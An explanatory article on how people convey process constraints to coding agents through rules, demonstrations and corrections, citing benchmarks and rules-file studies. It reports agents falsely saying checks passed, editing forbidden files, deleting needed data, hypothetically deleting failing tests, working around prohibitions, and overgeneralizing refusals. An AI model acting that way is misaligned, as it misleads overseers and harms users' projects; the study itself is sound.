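# Stated rules, demonstrations or corrections for conveying constraints on how a task is done

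## Constraints on how a task is done, and three ways to convey them

People who give a task to a robot, a software agent or a language model usually care about both the result and how the work gets done, as they do when they give a task to another person. A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce text and, increasingly, to act through other software. An outcome requirement applies to the finished result, and a person can check it without knowing how the system reached that result. A process constraint applies to how the system carries out the task, and the system can break it even when the result is right. Researchers in machine learning, robotics and software engineering study how people convey process constraints through stated rules, demonstrations or corrections.

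A coding agent is a language model that can read and edit files and run commands in a software project. Suppose a developer asks one to fix a bug in how an online shop calculates discounts. The agent fixes the bug and all the project's tests pass, so it has met the outcome requirement. But along the way it edited a database migration file, a script that changes the structure of a database and that each copy of the database normally runs once. Copies that already ran the old script will now differ from copies that run the new one. The agent also rewrote far more of the discount code than the team likes for a small bug.

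One sentence, "do not change existing migration files", would have ruled out the migration edit. "Too much code" is harder to define. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, planted small bugs in 400 short programs so that they knew the smallest possible repair for each. One bug needed only a single changed line, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, mostly safeguards that no test required. Both versions passed the same five tests. Reviewers who saw two repairs side by side largely agreed on which was more faithful to the original, so people do recognize excess editing. Instructions also help, but only partly. When the researchers asked models to keep as much of the original code as possible, the average excess editing fell by about a third.

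The line is harder to draw in a larger project. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) took thousands of successful agent patches, removed each piece in turn, and reran the tests to see whether the piece was needed. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the human developer had, but 61% of the extra edits were tests, which a team may well want. Agents left less unneeded code than developers by 2.3 percentage points when judged by the tests alone, but more by 4.5 points under a stricter check of behaviour. A cap on the number of changed lines would therefore forbid some work that the team would welcome.

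It is useful to treat the working program as the result and the agent's other effects on the project as part of the process, because the tests that certify the program don't check those effects. Both faults in the discount example therefore belong to the process, even though they are visible in the final files. Violations of other process constraints leave no trace in the files. *ContextCov* (2026) gives the example of VS Code, a code editor whose developers instruct agents never to run a particular compile command. An agent could run it and still deliver a perfect patch.

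*ANCHOR* (Zhu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) catalogues such constraints from real exchanges between developers and coding agents. Four of its ten categories (testing, the scope of changes, the order of work and the use of tools) account for most of the constraints in its benchmark. The best of 19 agent set-ups followed 70.1% of the individual constraints, but none followed every constraint on more than 19.0% of the tasks.

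The gap exists outside programming too. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) re-examined simulated customer-service conversations for an airline and a shop. It found a breach, such as ignoring company policy or telling the customer something false, in 27–78% of the conversations that the benchmark had counted as successes, depending on the model and setting. A language model did most of that judging, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

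Evidence from human reviewers also supports this. The evaluation group METR (2026) asked four maintainers of open-source projects to review 296 patches by agents from mid-2024 to late 2025. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged, even after METR adjusted for the maintainers' rejection of some human patches. Some rejections concerned style and project standards, but others concerned bugs that the tests had missed, so the result mixes violated constraints on how the task is done with failures of outcome.

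### Hard limits, preferences and the constrained decision problem

The developer's two complaints involve a hard limit and a preference. The team will not accept an edited migration file, however much time the edit saves. It prefers small patches, but weighs that preference against other things and might accept a big rewrite that removed a recurring source of bugs.

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, has a standard way to write such problems down. It is called a constrained Markov decision process:

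maximize R(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

subject to C(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d

Here sₜ is the situation at step t, which for the coding agent is the state of the files and whatever it has read so far. The action aₜ is what it does next, such as editing a line or running a test. The policy π is how it chooses an action in each situation. The reward r measures progress on the task, and the cost c measures breaches of the constraint. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. E is the average over all chance outcomes, so R(π) and C(π) are the expected total reward and the expected total cost. The threshold d is the largest expected cost that the person will accept. A problem can have several costs, each with its own threshold (*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, 2025), so it can include both the migration rule and the preference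 for small patches.

If costs are never negative, a threshold of zero produces a hard limit, because the agent may never take an action that has a cost. A threshold above zero produces a soft limit. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) distinguishes hard and soft limits in this way. A soft limit bounds only the average cost, so it can allow a rare but serious breach. For example, if editing a migration file has a cost of 1, the threshold d is 0.01 and there is no discounting, an agent that edits such a file in one run out of every hundred complies. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) avoids this by requiring the constraint to hold at every step instead of on average.

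Algorithms commonly solve the constrained problem by turning the limit into a penalty. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a version in which the agent maximizes R(π) − λ(C(π) − d), where λ is a non-negative number that the algorithm adjusts until the limit holds. Once λ settles, the constraint is an ordinary fixed penalty, which can fail when circumstances change.

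Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, show this with two routes to a goal. The short route earns a reward of 10 and passes through a certain spot; the longer route avoids the spot and earns 9. An expert always takes the longer one. A learner could conclude that the spot is off limits, or that passing through it carries a penalty of, say, 1.5, which reduces the short route's reward to 8.5. Both conclusions fit what the expert did. But if the longer route earned only 8, a learner that considered the spot off limits would still avoid it, while one that had learned the penalty would take the short route, because 8.5 is more than 8. In the same way, an agent that has learned only a penalty for touching migration files will touch one when the reward for doing so outweighs the penalty.

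Choosing a better reward does not always remove the difficulty. In *Reward is enough for convex MDPs*, Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021) showed that a fixed reward for each state and action cannot capture every goal in a class that includes constrained decision problems.

The agent also cannot work out the cost from the reward. Suppose r is 1 when all the tests pass and 0 otherwise. The patch that edits the migration file and the patch that leaves it alone both earn 1, whatever the team thinks about migration files. An agent could therefore know the reward perfectly and still not know that the cost exists. Information about c has to come from somewhere else, usually a person.

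### Three channels and a thinner relative

A channel is the form in which a person conveys a constraint. A stated rule puts the constraint into words before the task begins. A demonstration is an example of the task done acceptably. A correction is a change, objection or intervention that responds to something the learner did or proposed. A comparison is a judgment, given without a reason, of which of two behaviours is better.

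| Channel | Who acts first | What the person supplies | What the learner must infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated rule | The person, before work starts | Words: "do not change existing migration files" | Which files and which kinds of change the words cover |
| Demonstration | The person, by doing the task | A past bug fix that the team liked | Which features of the fix were required and which were accidental |
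| Correction | The learner, by acting or proposing | An undone edit, an objection, or a halt | What was wrong, and where else the objection holds |
| Comparison | The learner, or whoever prepares the pair | A choice between two patches | Which difference between the patches decided the choice |

Comparisons convey less than corrections. A developer who restores the migration file and trims the rewrite shows the agent that its patch was worse and what a better one looks like. If the developer only picks the better of two patches, the better one must already be in the pair, and the two may differ in many ways, so the agent may not learn which difference mattered. Language model training still relies heavily on comparisons. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2025) observe in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* that "reinforcement learning from human feedback" has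 become almost a synonym for learning from pairwise preferences, and they call for richer forms of feedback.

Cui, Koppol and colleagues use a different classification in *Understanding the Relationship between Interactions and Outcomes in Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning*, dividing interactions into showing, categorizing, sorting and evaluating. They count both demonstrations and spoken advice about what the learner should do as showing. Separating the two is useful for process constraints, because a rule states what is forbidden, while the learner has to guess it from a demonstration.

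### Feedback as a noisy choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed a single model for all of these channels. Whatever a person does to instruct a system, they treat it as a choice from a set of options, and they assume that people tend to choose options with higher value but make mistakes:

P(choice) ∝ exp(β × value)

∝ means "proportional to", so getting probabilities requires dividing by the sum of the same expression over all the options. The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If the developer chooses between two patches, one worth 1 to them and the other worth 0, they pick at random when β is 0, pick the better patch 73% of the time when β is 1, and pick it 95% of the time when β is 3. A learner uses the formula in reverse to infer what the person values from what they choose. It starts with many guesses about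 those values, sees a choice, and gives more weight to the guesses under which that choice was likely.

What separates the channels in this model is the set of options and the way each option translates into behaviour:

- For a comparison, the options are the two behaviours on display.
- For a demonstration, they are all the ways in which the person could have done the task.
- For a physical correction to a robot, they are all the pushes the person could have given, and the learner translates each push into a smoothly altered path.
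- For language, they are all the instructions the person might have given, and each one stands for the set of behaviours that fit it.

A person's choice can convey more information when they have more options. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that crosses a room with a rug in it. If a person compares two paths to the same destination and prefers the one around the rug to the one across it, the robot learns that they want it to avoid the rug, but it learns nothing about the destination. If the person instead demonstrates the path around the rug, the robot also learns that the destination is worth reaching, because the person could have gone anywhere.

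The model also explains why reading a rule literally can go wrong. A robot that never moves obeys the instruction "do not go into the water", but a person who wanted it to stand still would have said so. A learner that considers the other instructions the person could have given can infer that the robot is meant to move.

The weakness is that the learner usually has to assume which options the person considered, because nobody lists them. Suppose the developer undoes the migration edit and leaves the big rewrite alone. If the agent assumes the developer considered every possible change to the patch, it will treat the silence about the rewrite as approval, even though the developer may have run out of time.

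The formula also represents value as a single number, so it can express a constraint only as a low value for breaking it. This works well for the preference for small patches but less well for the migration rule because, as the two routes illustrate, behaviour that reveals a trade-off under current conditions does not show whether the person would ever accept the trade.

### Agreeing on the result, the process and the check

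An agent that has understood a constraint still has to follow it, and someone has to be able to check whether it did. *Interactive AI Alignment* (Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) divides the agreement between a user and an AI system into three parts. Specification alignment is agreement on what the system should produce. Process alignment is agreement on how it should produce it, and includes the user's ability to observe and steer the work. Evaluation alignment means helping the user verify and understand the output. In the discount example, the developer and the agent agreed that the discount should be correct but never discussed the process. Their only means of checking was the tests, which covered only the result.

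Terry and colleagues also describe a "process gulf", the difference between how a person and an AI system would carry out and represent a task. Image generators are an extreme case because many start from random noise and refine it, which no painter does. The user can bridge the gulf before, during or after the work. For example, one spreadsheet system writes code and translates it into plain-language steps. The user edits these steps, and the system then rewrites the code. People mostly use stated rules and demonstrations to agree on the process in advance, whereas they make corrections during or after the work.

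Checking a process constraint often requires a record of the work as well as the finished product. For example, a list of changed files can show that an agent edited a migration, but only a log of its actions can show whether it reproduced a bug before trying to fix it. The ANCHOR benchmark of Zhu and colleagues inspects both the final changes and the log. *MTAC-IFBench* (2026) uses one checklist for process constraints at every turn and a separate one for the finished software. The agent's own account is a poor substitute for a log. *AgentLens* (2026) summarizes 32 reviews of how well coding agents followed instructions, and at least ten describe verification failures, including agents that said checks had passed when the checks had failed or the tools were missing.

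Three tests apply to each way of conveying constraints. One is whether it misses tacit constraints, which a person follows or would enforce but does not state when asked for the rules. For example, a developer listing the team's rules may well remember the one about migration files but forget the one about patch size.

Another is whether it leads to overgeneralization. Every constraint has a scope, the set of situations in which the person means it to apply. A learner overgeneralizes when it applies the constraint outside that scope or infers a broader prohibition than the person meant. For example, an agent rebuked for editing an old migration file might refuse to write a new one when a feature needs it. The opposite error, undergeneralization, is failing to apply the constraint in a new situation within its scope, as when the agent leaves old migration files alone in one folder but edits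 those in the next.

The remaining test is burden, meaning the time, mental effort, physical effort and watching that a channel requires from the person. A rule about migration files takes seconds to write, while a correction requires the developer to read the patch closely enough to notice the edit. Burden can also reduce accuracy because the teacher's experience of an interaction affects the quality of what they provide, as Cui and colleagues point out.

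## Finding the constraints people leave unsaid

One sentence about migration files would have prevented the edit in the discount example, but the developer never wrote it. People leave constraints unsaid for at least three reasons, and the reason affects which channel can recover the constraint.

### Why constraints go unsaid

Sometimes a skill has become automatic. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". Most cyclists, for example, can't explain how they keep their balance. A developer may keep bug fixes small out of habit, without any rule in mind, so asking for the rule produces little. A demonstration works better because the developer follows the habit whenever they do the task. Fifty past fixes will show small patches even if the developer never mentions size. Corrections can also work, since people often recognize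 a breach they could not have described in advance, as the reviewers in Zhu, Lim and Kan's study did with excess editing.

In other cases the person could easily state the constraint but assumes that the listener knows it. The philosopher Paul Grice described this habit in "Logic and Conversation" (1975) with his maxim of quantity, that speakers should give as much information as the exchange requires and no more. A developer who asks a teammate to fix the discount does not add "and leave the old migration files alone", because everyone on the team knows that. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, observe that people make requests to AI agents in the same way, relying on shared context and expecting the agent to infer the rest. But the agent can't tell from silence alone whether the constraint is obvious or the person doesn't care.

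Stated rules work well for this kind of constraint because the person can already put it into words and only needs a reason to do so, often just a newcomer's question. Demonstrations work less well. For example, a past fix that leaves the migration files alone looks the same whether the developer avoided them or had no reason to touch them.

Third, people may leave a constraint unsaid because they haven't thought of the situation that triggers it. A developer who has never seen an agent delete a failing test to make the rest pass is unlikely to forbid it. Demonstrations rarely help, since the developer would never delete the test and so never shows the agent how to avoid doing so. A concrete case helps bring the constraint to mind, whether the case is hypothetical, remembered or produced by the agent's own mistake. Corrections therefore suit these constraints, but they may come after the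 damage is done unless the agent proposes its actions before taking them.

Polanyi's phrase fits only the automatic skill, but a constraint that goes unsaid for any of the three reasons is a tacit constraint.

### How much experts omit

*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (*Academic Medicine*, 2014) measured how much surgeons leave unsaid when they teach cricothyrotomy, an emergency procedure that opens an airway through the front of the neck. The researchers filmed three experts teaching it and later interviewed them. With the help of three more surgeons, they drew up a reference list of 46 steps and compared it with what each expert had said.

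While teaching, the experts left out an average of 71% of the 14 clinical knowledge steps, 51% of the 27 action steps and 73% of the five decision steps. They explained how to perform an action only 13% of the time. This last figure matters most for process constraints, because a learner who is told what to do but not how can reach the right result in a way the expert would not accept.

The interviews used cognitive task analysis, a structured method for drawing out knowledge that experts use without thinking about it. Each expert first described the procedure freely and then responded to the interviewer's prompts. The prompts raised the average share of steps described from 44% (20 steps) to 66% (31 steps).

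The study covered only three experts and one procedure, so the percentages could be quite different elsewhere. The researchers attribute the omissions to automatic knowledge, but their figures can't rule out the other reasons. An expert might skip some anatomy, for instance, assuming trainees have already learned it. Some missing steps may also be ones that a particular surgeon does differently. Still, the experts were teaching an emergency procedure, and prompting recovered 11 steps they had not volunteered.

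### How well AI agents fill the gaps

An agent that could infer unstated constraints would spare people much of this work. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter tested this ability in February 2026 with 205 scenarios on a simulated iPhone. Each scenario combines a simple request with requirements that the user doesn't mention but the agent can discover by looking around. For example, a user who asks an agent to delete old documents to free up space presumably wants to keep active projects and files that have no backup. An agent passes only if it meets every criterion on a checklist it can't see.

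The best of the 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, passed 48.3% of the scenarios. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter also examined 156 attempts that met some but not all of the criteria. Agents often acted without looking for relevant information, such as a conflict in the calendar, or changed a setting without checking whether the change should be temporary.

Later scores are only a little higher. On the *Implicit intelligence* leaderboard, which the data company Labelbox last updated in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 is first with 53.2%. Newer models do not always do better. GPT-5.4 passed 27.3% of the scenarios, while the older GPT-5 passed 44.9%. Success on a particular scenario is also hard to predict from the overall score. In one, a user wants to delete old interview recordings to free up storage. Four are past the retention period, but two of those are attached to unfinished tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2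 Pro deleted all four. Gemini 3 Flash, which passes only 30.2% of the scenarios, checked the reminders and kept the two the user still needed.

These pass rates do not estimate how often agents fail in everyday use. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept a scenario only if at least one leading model failed it and at least one passed. The agents also could not ask the user questions. Some scenarios test unstated requirements for the outcome, such as balanced sound when two people share a pair of earphones, so the score does not measure only how the agent does the task.

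*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) separates the two more clearly. It uses seven versions of each of 48 tasks. One version has full information, and in each of the other six, the goal, the context or the constraints are either ambiguous or missing. The researchers ran every combination of five models and four harnesses (the software that gives a model its context and runs its tools) three times on every version, for 20,160 runs in all. They scored completion and compliance separately, and always judged compliance by the constraints in the full version, even when the agent had not seen them.

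With full information, agents completed the task in 77.0% of runs and obeyed the constraints in 98.7%. The results were very different when information was missing or unclear:

| Problem with the request | Completed the task | Obeyed the constraints | Asked for clarification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 31.8% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 5.8% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 4.9% |

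A missing goal gives the agent a reason to ask because it gets in the way of the work, but a missing constraint doesn't get in the way. Agents completed about as many tasks when the constraints were left unstated as when they were stated, but every run they completed without them broke at least one. A user who looked only at the finished work would not have seen that anything was wrong.

At these rates, answering the agents' questions would help very little. Nobody answered them in the experiment, so Huang and colleagues estimated the benefit by replacing each run in which an agent asked a question with the average result of the same model and harness on the fully specified task. When constraints were missing, agents asked in 4.9% of runs. The replacement results for those runs had a success rate of 64.8%, where success means both completing the task and obeying the constraints. Multiplying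 the two rates gives an overall success rate of 3.2%, up from zero.

The 4.7% figure needs some care because agents lost marks for breaking restrictions nobody had told them about, in environments that contained tools leading to prohibited material. A careful engineer would probably guess some of these restrictions, such as not reading the root credentials to create a storage bucket, but others may be nearly impossible to guess. The result for ambiguous constraints is fairer to the agents because the request still hinted at a restriction. They broke the constraints in more than half of those runs.

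The harness also affects how often agents ask. Across the six incomplete versions, agents asked in 26.6% of runs with a harness called NullClaw and in 8.5–10.7% of runs with the other three. So developers can probably make agents ask more often without training a new model.

*sudo L7* (Heiner, Niebres and colleagues, 2026) tested several newer, stronger models on 60 deliberately vague requests to software engineers. In one task, a user wants the agent to fix a typo in a configuration file for Terraform, a tool that sets up servers and networks. The fix is trivial, but deploying it could replace a load balancer, the component that spreads traffic across servers. The agent has to notice this and warn the user before anything goes live. As of November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 passed 52.2% of its attempts, GPT-6.1 Sol passed 33.9%, and 13 of the 19 models passed less than 19%. Fable 5.2's predecessor,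 Claude Fable 5.1, passed 32.2%, so the ability may be improving quickly.

The *sudo L7* pass rate also depends on whether the code works and whether the agent reports honestly on what it did, so it is only a rough measure of how well agents infer constraints. The tasks are also hard by design, because each one starts from a point where a leading model had failed.

More caution alone would not fix these failures. Some tasks in *sudo L7* penalize agents for doing unnecessary work. In one, a user of a charity app asks for a way to split donations between organizations. Claude Opus 5.5 built a new system for this, and all 267 of its tests passed. But the app could already split donations, and the agent had come across the relevant code. An experienced engineer would have pointed to the existing feature and asked what the user needed. Heiner and colleagues note that a benchmark containing only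 hidden dangers would reward an agent that is suspicious of everything.

### Drawing the constraints out

Agents often guess unstated constraints wrong and seldom ask about them, so the person usually has to uncover them deliberately. A practical procedure combines a structured interview, a review of rejected work, concrete edge cases and questions from the agent.

First, a colleague interviews the developer, picking a recent task and going through it step by step. At each step, the colleague asks what the developer looked at, what they decided, what would have changed the decision and what a newcomer would get wrong. For the discount bug, asking "What did you do before you changed any code?" might reveal that the developer always reproduces a bug first. Small questions like this help with automatic skills because one step is easier to describe than a whole way of working. An interviewer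 who claims to know nothing about the project also gives the developer a reason to state what everyone on the team takes for granted. The surgeons' interviews suggest that this method recovers a good deal but leaves gaps.

The team can then look through work it has already rejected, such as patches that reviewers sent back. For each one, the developer asks whether the same objection would apply to similar changes in the future and, if so, records it as a possible rule. This adds little work because reviewers have already done the hard part of noticing the problem. It can also reveal constraints that nobody would have thought of in an interview. Heiner and colleagues used failures in a similar way when they built *sudo L7*. After experts wrote the criteria for a task, the researchers ran many attempts by several agents and checked whether the criteria covered what the agents did.

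Rejected work contains only the breaches that happened and that someone noticed. If people did most of the past work, it may not include the mistakes that agents tend to make. Reviewers also reject patches for ordinary bugs, as METR's maintainers did, so the developer has to separate those rejections from objections to how the author did the work.

Developers can use edge cases to prepare for situations that have not come up yet, by describing a few cases close to the boundary of a rule and deciding each one. For the migration rule, the cases might include an old file with a typo in a comment, a file that no database has run yet, and a new file for a new feature. The developer's decisions often differ from what the rule seems to require. In an experiment from *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023), one participant wrote that an email address should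 end in ".com" or "co.uk", but later accepted one that ended in ".edu". The participant had probably not thought of universities when writing the rule.

People can also be wrong about what drives their choices. Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, showed 50 people pairs of emails and asked which one they would rather have AI help with. The effort of writing an email predicted their choices and its urgency did not, but on average they ranked urgency as the most important factor. A rule based on the stated rankings predicted choices correctly 57.7% of the time, compared with 61.3% for a rule based on the choices themselves.

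This evidence is modest because the difference in accuracy is small, and the average ranks of urgency and effort were almost the same, at 2.06 and 2.18 out of 4. The study is also about when people want help rather than constraints on how the help works. But it gives another reason to test a stated rule against specific cases before relying on it.

### Letting the system ask

Thinking of good edge cases takes effort, and a language model can do some of it. This was the main subject of the experiment by Li and colleagues. They treat the choice of method as a trade-off and look for the one with the lowest expected value of

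α × cost + β × disagreement

where cost is the person's time and mental effort, disagreement measures how far the system's decisions differ from those the person would have made, and α and β set how much each matters.

The experiment had 388 participants and covered three subjects: which online articles a person would want to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept. Some participants wrote a short description of their preferences. Others spent five minutes responding to GPT-4, which either made up cases for them to judge or asked yes-or-no or open-ended questions. For the articles, two further groups labelled existing examples instead, which can suit preferences people find hard to define. GPT-4 then predicted each person's decisions on new cases from what they had provided.

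GPT-4's questions led to better predictions than the written descriptions in six of ten comparisons, and in seven of ten when the measure also included how quickly the predictions improved. Yes-or-no questions beat the written descriptions on all three subjects, although the result for stealing bread was not statistically clear. On the email task, the written descriptions led to slightly worse predictions than giving GPT-4 no information. That difference may be noise, or it may come from cases like the ".edu" address, in which a rule stated confidently but incompletely misled the model.

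Participants generally found that answering the questions took no more mental effort than writing a description, and often took less. The difference was clearest when they judged cases or answered yes-or-no questions, probably because they didn't have to decide what was relevant or how to phrase it. Some said the questions raised considerations they had not thought of.

This is an early result, and it applies only partly to constraints on how a task is done. The model was GPT-4, each combination of method and subject had only 20–30 participants, and only some of the differences were statistically significant. Participants judged finished things, such as an article or an email address, rather than how an agent did a job. A model can generate plausible edge cases from general knowledge, but its questions may miss a convention that only one team uses.

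Later work studies agents that must decide what to ask. *SWE-Clar*, a benchmark from October 2026, gives coding agents such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 incomplete requirements for 100 new pieces of software and has them finish asking questions before they start building. It scores the clarification separately from the finished software, so an agent that correctly guesses a missing requirement gets no credit for clarifying it.

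The results of Huang and colleagues suggest that it is risky for users of today's agents to wait for questions. They advise users to say first which operations and data the agent may use, because agents rarely ask about these. A developer can also tell the agent to ask at specific points. "Before you edit a file outside the discount module, tell me which file and why" is more likely to bring up the migration rule than "ask if anything is unclear", because an agent that is missing a constraint usually has no sign that anything is unclear. Huang and colleagues also recommend that harnesses let agents question the user before taking an action that depends on the answer.

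Each question also interrupts the person. *Less Back-and-Forth* (2026) points out that even a strong answer loses value if the user needs too many turns to get it. It makes sense for the agent to save questions for actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting data or deploying a change, and to guess at things like the size of a patch, which the developer can easily trim afterwards.

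## Stating rules in writing

After a team has uncovered a constraint, someone has to put it into words that an agent will apply correctly. A full process rule has six parts:

- a trigger, the point in the work at which the rule matters
- the act that the rule requires or forbids
- the scope of the rule
- any exceptions
- the reason for the rule
- the evidence that would show a breach

Many useful rules are shorter, but a writer who considers each part is less likely to leave one out by accident.

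### Rewriting a vague rule

Suppose the developer in the discount example first writes "Be careful with migrations." This doesn't specify an act, so neither the agent nor a reviewer could tell whether a particular edit broke the rule. "Do not edit migration files" does specify an act, but it is too broad, because it would also prevent an agent from correcting a mistake in a new migration it had written.

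The developer wants to protect files that some copy of the database has already run. The agent usually can't see which files those are, so the rule's scope has to depend on something it can see. "Migration files already on the main branch" works because the main branch is the version of the project the whole team shares.

Edge cases help to settle a rule's exceptions. Flyway, a widely used migration tool, stores a checksum of each file it runs (a number calculated from the file's contents) and reports an error if the file later changes, even if the change only corrects a typo in a comment. So the rule makes no exception for comments, but it does for a file that the agent created on its own branch.

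A bare prohibition also leaves the agent stuck when the task really does need a different database structure, and it may then look for a way around the rule. The developer can avoid this by adding a trigger and saying what to do instead. With a reason and a check, the rule becomes:

> To change the database structure, add a new file in the migrations folder. Do not edit, rename or delete a migration file on the main branch, even to correct a comment. You may edit a file that you created on the current branch. Databases that have already run a file will not run it again, so an edit would leave some databases with a different structure from others. Before you finish, compare your branch with main and confirm that every migration file on main is unchanged.

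The preference for small patches needs a different kind of rule, one that requires an explanation for a large patch instead of forbidding it. A strict cap on changed lines would discourage agents from adding tests, which made up most of the extra edits that Goel and colleagues found. The developer could write: "For a bug fix, change only what the fix needs, apart from tests. If you need to change more than 40 lines outside the tests, explain why before you continue."

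Many real instructions lack some of these parts. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, used a language model to extract 14,902 candidate instructions from 621 versions of the files that guide coding agents. The model classified 69.3% as explicit, and 58.6% as both explicit and concrete enough to act on. The researchers advise developers to limit each rule to one behaviour, phrase it as a command, and avoid qualifiers such as "when appropriate", which leave the agent to decide what the rule means.

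At most 44.0% of the candidates also described something a reviewer could check in the files that the agent changed. For example, "Run the linter" is clear, but running a linter, a program that looks for likely errors, may not change any files. Voria and colleagues recommend rules that reviewers can check from the files. That is sensible where there is a choice, but following it strictly would exclude many process constraints, such as those on the order of work. For these, the rule's writer can specify which log entry would show a breach or require the agent to attach the linter's output.

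### Why a rule never quite fits its purpose

Even a carefully written rule has doubtful cases. In "Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals" (1958), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that bans vehicles from a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. Hart called the clear cases the core of the rule and the doubtful ones its penumbra.

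Rules for coding agents also have a penumbra of unclear cases. The rule "Use pnpm" specifies a program for installing JavaScript packages. It clearly excludes npm, the usual alternative, but it may or may not exclude yarn and bun, and it may apply to the whole project or only to one folder. *ContextCov*, a system that turns written rules into automatic checks, applies the strict reading and blocks all three alternatives everywhere. It overgeneralizes on purpose because, its developer Reshabh Sharma argues, a person can override a wrongful block, whereas a breach that nobody notices does lasting damage. This is reasonable if someone is available to lift the block, but less so if an agent is working alone overnight.

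Frederick Schauer, another legal philosopher, examined how a perfectly clear rule can still fit its purpose badly in *Playing by the Rules* (1991). A restaurant that wants to protect its customers from disturbance might put up a sign saying "No dogs". The sign keeps out a quiet dog that would bother nobody, so it is over-inclusive. It doesn't keep out other animals, even noisy ones, so it is also under-inclusive. The mismatch arises because the rule applies to a category, dogs, that is only usually associated with the disturbance the owner wants to prevent.

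The migration rule is meant to give every copy of the database the same structure. It is over-inclusive because it protects even a file that reached the main branch an hour ago and has not yet run on any database. It is under-inclusive because an agent can change what an old migration does without touching the migration file, by editing a function that the migration calls from elsewhere in the project. The developer could add both cases to the rule, but each addition would be another generalization with its own exceptions.

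Schauer argues that following a rule can make sense even when it clearly misses its purpose, because whoever applies it may also misjudge the purpose. The rule should be followed literally when doing so prevents more harm from bad judgment than the rule's poor fit causes. An agent that can't tell which databases have run a file should therefore obey the migration rule as written, though one with reliable access to the deployment records might do better by following the rule's purpose.

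Giving the reason for a rule helps the agent handle cases the rule doesn't cover. An agent that knows why old migrations matter has grounds to leave the shared function alone, or to warn the developer before changing it. But the agent can also use the reason to justify its own exceptions. For example, it might decide that editing a migration file is fine because no database has run it. If a mistake would be serious, the rule should specify who decides, for example "If you think the reason does not apply, ask before you edit."

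Developers usually give agents directives without reasons. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) cites a census of 22,854 popular software projects in which 74% of directives to agents had no reason attached. It is unclear how much a reason improves compliance. McMillan's experiment, described below, gave the agent the same reason in every session, so it can't show whether the reason made a difference.

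### What teams put in rules files

The largest body of evidence on stated rules comes from the rules files of coding agents. An agent loads these plain text files, which have names such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, at the start of each session. According to figures from the AGENTS.md website cited in *ContextCov*, more than 60,000 public repositories (online stores for a project's files and their history) contain one.

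*Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines 2,303 rules files from 1,925 repositories. It describes the files as generally long, with a median of 535 words for GitHub Copilot, 485 for Claude Code and 336 for OpenAI Codex. Of the 332 files whose contents the researchers sorted by hand, about three-quarters covered testing, 70.8% covered details such as coding style, and 65.1% covered the development process, including the use of version control. Only 14.8% mentioned security and 14.5% performance. Some of this content describes the project and does not constrain the agent.

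Developers keep revising these files, mostly by adding to them, and old rules tend to stay. Between 59% and 67% of the files, depending on the agent, changed in more than one commit (a saved set of changes). A typical revision of a Claude Code file added 57 words, while the median deletion was under 15 words for all three agents. In a sample of 100 revisions, 66 added instructions, 32 reworded existing ones and 19 removed some.

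*Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines why rules change, using 7,310 rules from 83 projects built with AI coding tools and a survey of 99 practitioners, mostly from other projects. Of the practitioners, 48% said they add rules only when the AI makes a mistake, and 72% said they have an AI draft the rules and then refine them. They rated rules about the system's overall architecture most important, but these made up only 2.7% of the rules in the projects. The largest category, workflow conventions, was among those they rated lowest.

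When asked why they change rules, 77.8% of the practitioners chose correcting the AI's errors. In the projects' histories, however, correcting errors was the reason for only 6.35% of the changes the researchers could explain. The two figures measure different things, because practitioners could choose several reasons without saying how often each applied, while the researchers gave each change a single reason. The researchers could also identify the reason for only 504 of 1,540 changes, and developers who add a rule after an agent's mistake don't always record the mistake.

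In 22 of the 32 cases where developers corrected an error, they added a new rule instead of repairing an old one. Adding a rule is quick, but the new rule tends to fit the mistake that prompted it and may be too narrow or too broad for the next case.

Cai and colleagues also compared work before and after 160 rule changes and found that compliance rose from 49% to 72% on average. Some of the increase probably came from the developers themselves, because compliance had already reached 76% in the commit that changed the rule. Teams adopting a convention often write the rule and tidy the code at the same time.

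### How often agents follow written rules

In real projects, agents seem to follow most rules either always or never. Voria and colleagues generated a small program to test each rule and ran these programs on commits by Copilot, Claude Code and Codex. They could evaluate 2,053 rules. Compliance averaged 59.8%, but agents followed 54.4% of the rules every time they applied and 37.3% not once. A developer who sees agents follow a few rules therefore learns little about whether they follow the others.

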